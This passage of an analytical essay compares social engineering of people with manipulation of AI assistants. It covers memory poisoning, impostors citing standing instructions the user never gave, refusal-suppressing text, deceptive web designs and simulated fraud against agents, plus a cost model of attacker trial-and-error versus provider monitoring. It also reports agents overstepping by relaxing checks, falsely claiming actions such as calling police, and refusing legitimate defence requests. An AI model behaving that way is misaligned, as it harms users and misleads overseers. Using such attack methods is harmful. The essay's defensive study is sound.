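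Yildirim also tried a stock text that was meant to suppress refusals and contained no personal facts. It raised DeepSeek 3.2's score on the harmful tasks from 38.9 to 85.3 per cent, a far bigger change than any personal detail produced, but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 10.2 to 4.3 per cent. This suggests that it would have been more useful here for an attacker to know which model they were targeting than to have personal details about the user.

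Memory can also affect what an agent does when nobody has asked for anything improper. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that stored notes influence unrelated tasks and the settings an agent chooses for its tools. A note that the user likes speed or tolerates risk may lead the agent to relax checks or approval steps. If Maureen's assistant paid her bills, a remark about hating paperwork could make it more likely to pay a fraudulent invoice, even if the fraudster did not know about the remark.

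Developers can reduce the effect on refusals without deleting memories. Guo and colleagues had the agent look for notes that might make a request seem legitimate, then reminded the model not to use personal information to excuse anything unsafe. With GPT-4o mini, compliance fell by 19 to 32 per cent, depending on the memory system. In two of the three systems, compliance was lower than without memory. The assistant mostly kept its ability to answer questions from memory in those two, but became noticeably worse at it in the third.

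### False memories

An attacker who can add entries to an assistant's memory need not rely on existing ones. Guo and colleagues cite several studies in which planted entries changed what an agent did. The assistant may later treat a false entry as background knowledge about its user. If true and harmless notes can weaken refusals, false notes designed to do so could plausibly weaken them further, though Guo and colleagues did not compare the two.

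Planting an entry takes access but little knowledge of the user. The attacker can invent whatever interest or arrangement would make his later request look normal. Knowing that Maureen loves clocks would help him only if he wanted an entry she would not notice when reviewing the list.

With some assistants, an impostor may not even need to plant an entry. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, includes questions about things the user never told the assistant, and counts going along with such questions as a form of sycophancy. An impostor could exploit this fault by referring to a standing instruction that Maureen never gave.

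### Who the assistant thinks is asking

Users can change a model's response by saying something about themselves, even if the model has no stored memory of them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a profession to users' questions and measured how strongly the model's activations represented expertise. In nearly every field, the measure was higher with a relevant profession than with professions chosen at random from other fields. This shows that the claim affects the model's activations, but not that it changes which requests the model will grant.

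Other studies measured the replies. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), users stated their politics before asking about Catalan independence. One model's average position ranged from 1.74 for strong unionists to 9.81 for strong supporters of independence, on a scale where the researchers scored a refusal as 5. A second model answered 56 per cent of questions from strong unionists and 5 per cent from strong supporters of independence. A third refused nearly every question, whatever the user's politics.

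Whether a model refuses a joke can also depend on who is telling it. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models' refusal rate for jokes was about 15 percentage points lower when the stated speaker was blind or a janitor. Claude's refusal rate was 20 points higher when a straight speaker joked about bisexual people.

A true claim can also fail to persuade a model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer networks, where every request was legitimate. The models still refused 12.2 per cent of them. They refused far more often when a request contained words associated with attacks, even if the user said the work was authorised.

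An attacker can claim to be an expert, a unionist or an authorised defender without knowing anything about any real person. Knowing how the particular model reacts to the claim would be more useful, since the claim can make a model either more or less likely to comply.

### What the attacker needs to know about the user

A thief who has Maureen's password also gets the assistant's memory of her. That memory can affect what the assistant refuses, even if he hasn't read it. If he wants to write a request that fits her life, he can look through her notes and old chats first, so researching her beforehand would save him only a few minutes. He may not need to persuade the assistant at all, because he can already read her conversations and uploaded files.

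Without access to Maureen's account, he would usually be talking to an assistant that has none of her memories. In Guo and colleagues' tests, tailoring a harmful request to someone's life gave no advantage when the assistant had no memories of that person. Personal facts might still help him impersonate her to an agent that handles her mail, but in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the owner's name and a supposedly urgent project were enough to obtain private email.

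Maureen's interests would matter most if he could send text to an assistant that had its memory of her loaded, for instance in an email that it sorts for her. A message about a clock part or care fees might fit her notes well enough to seem routine. This is the most promising use of a user profile against an assistant, but it is untested. In the experiments on memory by Guo and Bhattacharjee and their colleagues, the user made the request, and an email from a stranger should carry less authority. Even if the method worked, he could find both subjects in Maureen's public posts.

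| Premise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Route 4: persuade the model** | |
| Outputs reveal which model wrote them | Holds, if the attacker has samples from the likely candidates |
| Models have lasting tendencies that an outsider can observe | Holds for how often they refuse |
| Answers to a personality questionnaire predict what a model will grant | Untested |
| Outputs reveal a passing state that an attacker could exploit | Fails for desperation, which changed behaviour without visible signs |
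| An approach based on a model's own profile beats a stock argument | Untested against an approach chosen for a different model |
| **Route 3: influence the assistant through facts about its user** | |
| Stored facts about a user change what the assistant accepts or grants | Holds for most models tested, mainly when the facts fit the request |
| A claimed identity changes what the assistant grants | Holds, but the direction depends on the model and the claim |
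| The attacker must know the user's interests in advance | Fails if he has the account, can plant memories or only needs to claim a role |
| Knowing them helps an outsider whose text reaches the assistant | Untested |

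## Human and model targets compared

An experienced social engineer might study an assistant as they would a person. Some of their experience would carry over, since false authority and false urgency can work on both people and models. But a model runs as many copies, may keep no record of a failed attempt, and changes when its developer retrains it, all of which affect how useful a profile is to an attacker.

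### One person and many copies

Maureen is one target, but her assistant may be running as thousands of copies, each serving a different user. A story that gets one copy to release a file may work on the others too.

How well a result on one copy of a model predicts results on other copies depends on how consistent the model is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the settings that control the randomness of replies. Depending on the model, between 72 and 82 per cent of requests got the same type of reply every time (a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer). Each model was less consistent on the requests it granted more often. A failed attempt on one copy therefore probably predicts results on other copies better than a successful one does.

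People share weaknesses too, which is why mass-mailed scams can work. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added deceptive designs, such as hidden charges and pre-ticked boxes, to 55 real shopping and booking websites. The 29 people in the study avoided 67.5 per cent of the designs, and five AI agents avoided between 62.4 and 68.3 per cent. When a design hid important information, people avoided it only 18 per cent of the time and agents 8 to 15 per cent. A shop can therefore fool most visitors, human or AI, by hiding information, even if it knows nothing about them.

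*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports a very different result for agents. On websites built for the test, deceptive designs worked on agents in 60 to 79 per cent of tasks and on people in 31 per cent. People fell for about a third of the designs in both studies. Both studies included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that the difference for agents came from the designs or from the software connecting the models to a browser. If it was the software, two products that run the same model may not share all their weaknesses.

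### Second attempts

If Maureen sees through a call from "the care home", she will be warier of the next one and may warn her colleagues. An assistant with no record of a failed attempt has no reason to be warier of the next one. One impostor in Shapira and colleagues' experiment succeeded simply by starting a new private conversation. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) that people build defences through repeated dealings with others and that current models do not.

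Memory narrows this gap if the assistant records the attempt. The provider can do more, because it can compare conversations across users. A thousand people who each delete an odd email may never find out that they all got the same one, but a provider could spot similar messages in its logs. It cannot do this for a model that runs on somebody else's computer.

A successful deception can outlast the conversation. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) studied agents that all ran on a small model and relied on each other's reports. After Boots corrected a false source, clearing the agents' earlier dialogue brought no clear improvement. Telling them which later reports had relied on that source helped more. They then repaired 36 of 63 reports, compared with 16 of 63 when the correction omitted this information. So an attacker may benefit from documents that preserve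 a successful deception, as well as from an agent that doesn't remember his failed attempts.

### Where the profile comes from

Attackers have to piece together a person's profile from posts or a stolen log, and may end up with facts about someone else. They can question a model as often as they like, and can also read its developer's rules and other people's tests of it. But their rivals and the developer can do the same, so this research gives them little lasting advantage.

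A model's answers can also mislead someone profiling it. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a chatbot will say a fast-food worker should not give a customer all the money, but this answer doesn't show what the chatbot would do if it were taking the orders.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents act when a model playing a fraudster sends them messages. The agents controlled simulated bank accounts, shops and password managers. In the Chinese-language tasks, the fraud succeeded between 16.9 and 84.3 per cent of the time, depending on the agent's model. Agents also claimed to have done things they had not, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 tasks, so a profile based on its own account of its behaviour would have been inaccurate.

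Results also varied by language. GPT-5.4 fell for 18.1 per cent of the Chinese frauds and 43.1 per cent of the English ones, while Gemini 3.1 did better in English than in Chinese. The researchers wrote the two sets of tasks separately, so language may not be the only reason, but a profile based on one set would have been a poor predictor of results on the other.

The same study gives some evidence of how much knowing about the user helps a fraudster. Against the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, the fraud succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time when the fraudster knew very little about the user, and 94.9 per cent when the fraudster knew a lot and had accomplices to confirm the story. Across the models, success rates rose most sharply when the fraudster gained detailed personal information and the agent could no longer check with the family. The researchers think the loss of checking caused the rise,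 but because both conditions changed at once, the experiment cannot show how much the information contributed.

### Where a mood comes from

Maureen's mood depends on her mother's health, the care home's fee and how she slept. An attacker can find out how she is feeling and wait for a bad night. A model's emotion-like patterns come largely from the text it is processing, so the attacker would have to induce the state he wanted, but he could do so at any hour.

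The contrast is partial, because people's feelings also respond to what an attacker writes. In the slow investment frauds that Schneier and Raghavan describe, scammers spend a long time building trust before they ask for money. An assistant also reads text that the attacker didn't write. If Maureen has just sent her assistant several frightened messages, they may still be in the conversation when it opens the attacker's email. The attacker would then have a state to discover, though nobody has tested whether it would make the assistant easier to deceive.

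### Learning from attacks

People learn about manipulation slowly and mostly one at a time, whereas a developer can retrain a model and replace every copy it runs. A profile of a model may therefore go out of date overnight. A profile of a person may stay accurate for longer, since an interest like Maureen's in clocks will probably last for years.

He, Han and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B on simulated frauds, which cut the frauds' success rate from 84.3 to 38.8 per cent. The retrained model refused only 5 per cent of legitimate requests. Adding safety instructions to GPT-5.4's system prompt was more effective, cutting the rate from 18.1 to 0.6 per cent, but the model then refused 55 per cent of legitimate requests, up from 45 per cent. Even with the safety instructions, frauds succeeded 45 per cent of the time when the fraudster's messages included text written as commands to the agent.

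Schneier and Raghavan argue that developers can block particular tricks of this kind once they know about them, but cannot yet block the whole class. A newer model is not necessarily harder to fool. Cuvin and colleagues found that deceptive designs worked better on larger models and on those that reasoned for longer. Developers also can't update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

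### Recognising a tactic

In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) propose that people learn to deal with advertisers and salespeople by forming beliefs about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond to them. When people recognise a tactic, they interpret the message differently. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose online listing has no hygiene grade. A diner may take this for a glitch until it occurs to them that the restaurant could be hiding a bad grade.

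People's knowledge of persuasion grows with age and exposure to marketing, according to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, and they may generalize it into a rule such as "all advertising is untruthful". The 2021 meta-analysis *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* reports that this knowledge usually makes people more resistant to persuasion, though findings vary considerably.

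The variation may be partly because people need to think of the persuader's motive and have enough attention to spare, a condition that *Persuasion and attitude change* attributes to Campbell and Kirmani. This gives a more precise reason to expect a bad night to help a fraudster. Maureen might know that a false deadline is a common trick and still fail to think of it at two in the morning.

A warning doesn't always help, even when people are alert. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that disclosing sponsorship made people think less of the brand. But in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, people followed a chatbot's bad advice just as often when they knew it came from a bank with a stake in their choice.

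Models have learned from much writing about fraud, and they sometimes name a tactic in their reasoning. The theory fully applies to them only if recognising a tactic also changes what they do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 deceptive designs and measured recognition and avoidance separately. No agent explicitly recognised more than six of the designs.

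Agents often noticed a trick and still went along with it. Two agents noted that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, and left it ticked. In a different task, one of them also noticed a duplicate item in the shopping basket and went on to pay. When 22 people tried the same tasks, 70 per cent of those who faced the extra item dealt with it. Tang and colleagues think the agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user. People also fail to act on what they notice, often from habit or because resisting takes effort.

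Conversely, all six agents avoided designs that used shame or false urgency, generally without mentioning the manipulation. Some had simply picked the first reasonable item. Their written reasoning may leave out things that influenced them, so the study could have underestimated how often they recognized manipulation. Either way, an attacker can't reliably tell from a model's comments whether a tactic is working.

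The theory's account of knowing tactics therefore seems to apply to models better than its account of coping with them. Developers could supply the missing coping step with a rule that makes an agent stop and ask its user. The two commercial agents in the study sometimes did this before sharing information or accepting terms.

### Who bears the loss

When a fraudster deceives an agent, the loss falls on the agent's user or on someone else whose data or money the agent handles. In He, Han and colleagues' simulation, the frauds against Qwen3-8B cost users an average of ¥3,536 (roughly $500) per task. Some agents also had their own spending allowance, but in real life that money would belong to a person or a business.

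An attacker may need two kinds of information: how to deceive the model, and which users have something worth taking. Fraud against people can also involve deceiving one party to steal from another, as when a fraudster tricks a school employee into handing over the school's money. But the employee would have to face the school's governors afterwards, which gives them a reason to be careful that an AI agent may lack.

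### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Suppose a fraudster tries the same scam on 1,000 people and on 1,000 copies of one assistant. Sending messages costs nothing, and each success brings in $50. A generic message works 2 per cent of the time and a tailored one 3 per cent. These figures are invented.

Among the people, the stock message gets 20 successes, worth $1,000, and the tailored one gets 30, worth $1,500. Profiling is worth $500 in total, or 50 cents per person. In general, it pays when

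cost per profile < value of a success × (tailored rate − stock rate).

Software that profiles someone for a few cents easily meets this condition. If research by hand costs $10 per person, a success has to bring in more than $1,000. Maureen's access to the school's account might justify that, but most people's savings would not. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues more generally that attackers who put effort into each target reach far fewer people, so they must find unusually valuable ones.

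The value of a stolen log to an attacker depends on how much better it works than a profile based on public posts. If posts raise the success rate to 3 per cent and logs raise it to 3.5, the log is worth only another 25 cents per person.

Profiles can also save a fraudster time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that attackers lose money on targets who yield nothing. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people reply to the stock message, 20 eventually pay $50 each, and each conversation costs the fraudster $12 in time. He spends $1,200 to make $1,000. If profiles let him ignore 60 of those who reply, including two who would have paid, he spends $480 to make $900. He makes a $420 profit, before paying for the profiles, without becoming more persuasive.

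The result for the copies depends on whether their weaknesses are independent. If each copy independently has a 2 per cent chance of giving in to the stock message, the fraudster again gets about 20 successes with that message and 30 with the tailored one. But one profile of the model works for every copy, so he can spend up to $500 on it. With a million copies, he could spend up to $500,000.

Now suppose the copies are identical, so a message works on all of them or none. A successful message is worth $50,000, and the fraudster can look for one by testing different messages on his own copy. If each new message has a 2 per cent chance of working, he will need 50 tries on average, or about 33 with the profile. At one cent per try, the profile saves him 17 cents. Shared weaknesses make the fraud far more profitable, but the profile is almost worthless because he can test messages so cheaply.

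That changes if the provider notices the failures and closes his account. If each of *k* different messages has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Tries before the provider stops him | Chance of success without a profile | With a profile | Value of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 3.0% | $500 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 26.3% | about $4,000 |
| 40 | 55.4% | 70.4% | about $7,500 |
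| 200 | 98.2% | 99.8% | about $770 |
| 500 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | about $2 |

Monitoring can therefore make profiling more attractive, even though it lowers the fraudster's total takings. The profile is worth most at about 40 tries, when he has a reasonable chance of finding a weakness but can't count on it.

Real copies fall between identical and independent, because operators give them different instructions and users give them different memories. If a message that works in testing succeeds on only 300 of the 1,000 copies, the profile's value after 40 tries falls from $7,500 to $2,250. If the developer blocks the trick after the first 100 thefts from identical copies, the value falls to $750. Similar messages also tend to fail together, so extra tries would help less than they do in the table.

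People's responses are not fully independent either. A fraudster can test several stock messages on the first hundred people and send the best one to the rest, which again reduces the benefit of profiling each person.

The most doubtful assumption is that profiling a model raises the success rate at all, let alone by half. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) compared arguments with repetition. By the third turn, repeating a wrong position had persuaded two GPT-4o models in 32.2 per cent of cases, and evidence-based arguments had persuaded them in 40.9 per cent. For small open models, the figures were 76.0 per cent for repetition and 74.0 per cent for evidence. If a developed argument adds so little to repetition, tailoring it to the model may not add much more.

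| | Person | Model | Consequence for profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | One | Many similar copies | One profile can serve them all, but so can trial and error |
| After a failed attempt | Usually remembers | May start afresh | Worth little if retries are unlimited |
| Source of the profile | Posts and private records | Answers, published rules and tests | Little advantage over others who can study the same model |
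| Mood | Partly set by life outside the conversation | Set largely by the text | Timing matters more for people |
| Learning | Slow and individual | One update can change every copy the developer runs | A model's profile can expire suddenly |
| Recognising a tactic | Often increases resistance | Often makes no difference | A model's comments are a poor guide to what works |
| Who loses | The target or an employer | The user or a third party | The attacker still needs to find valuable users |
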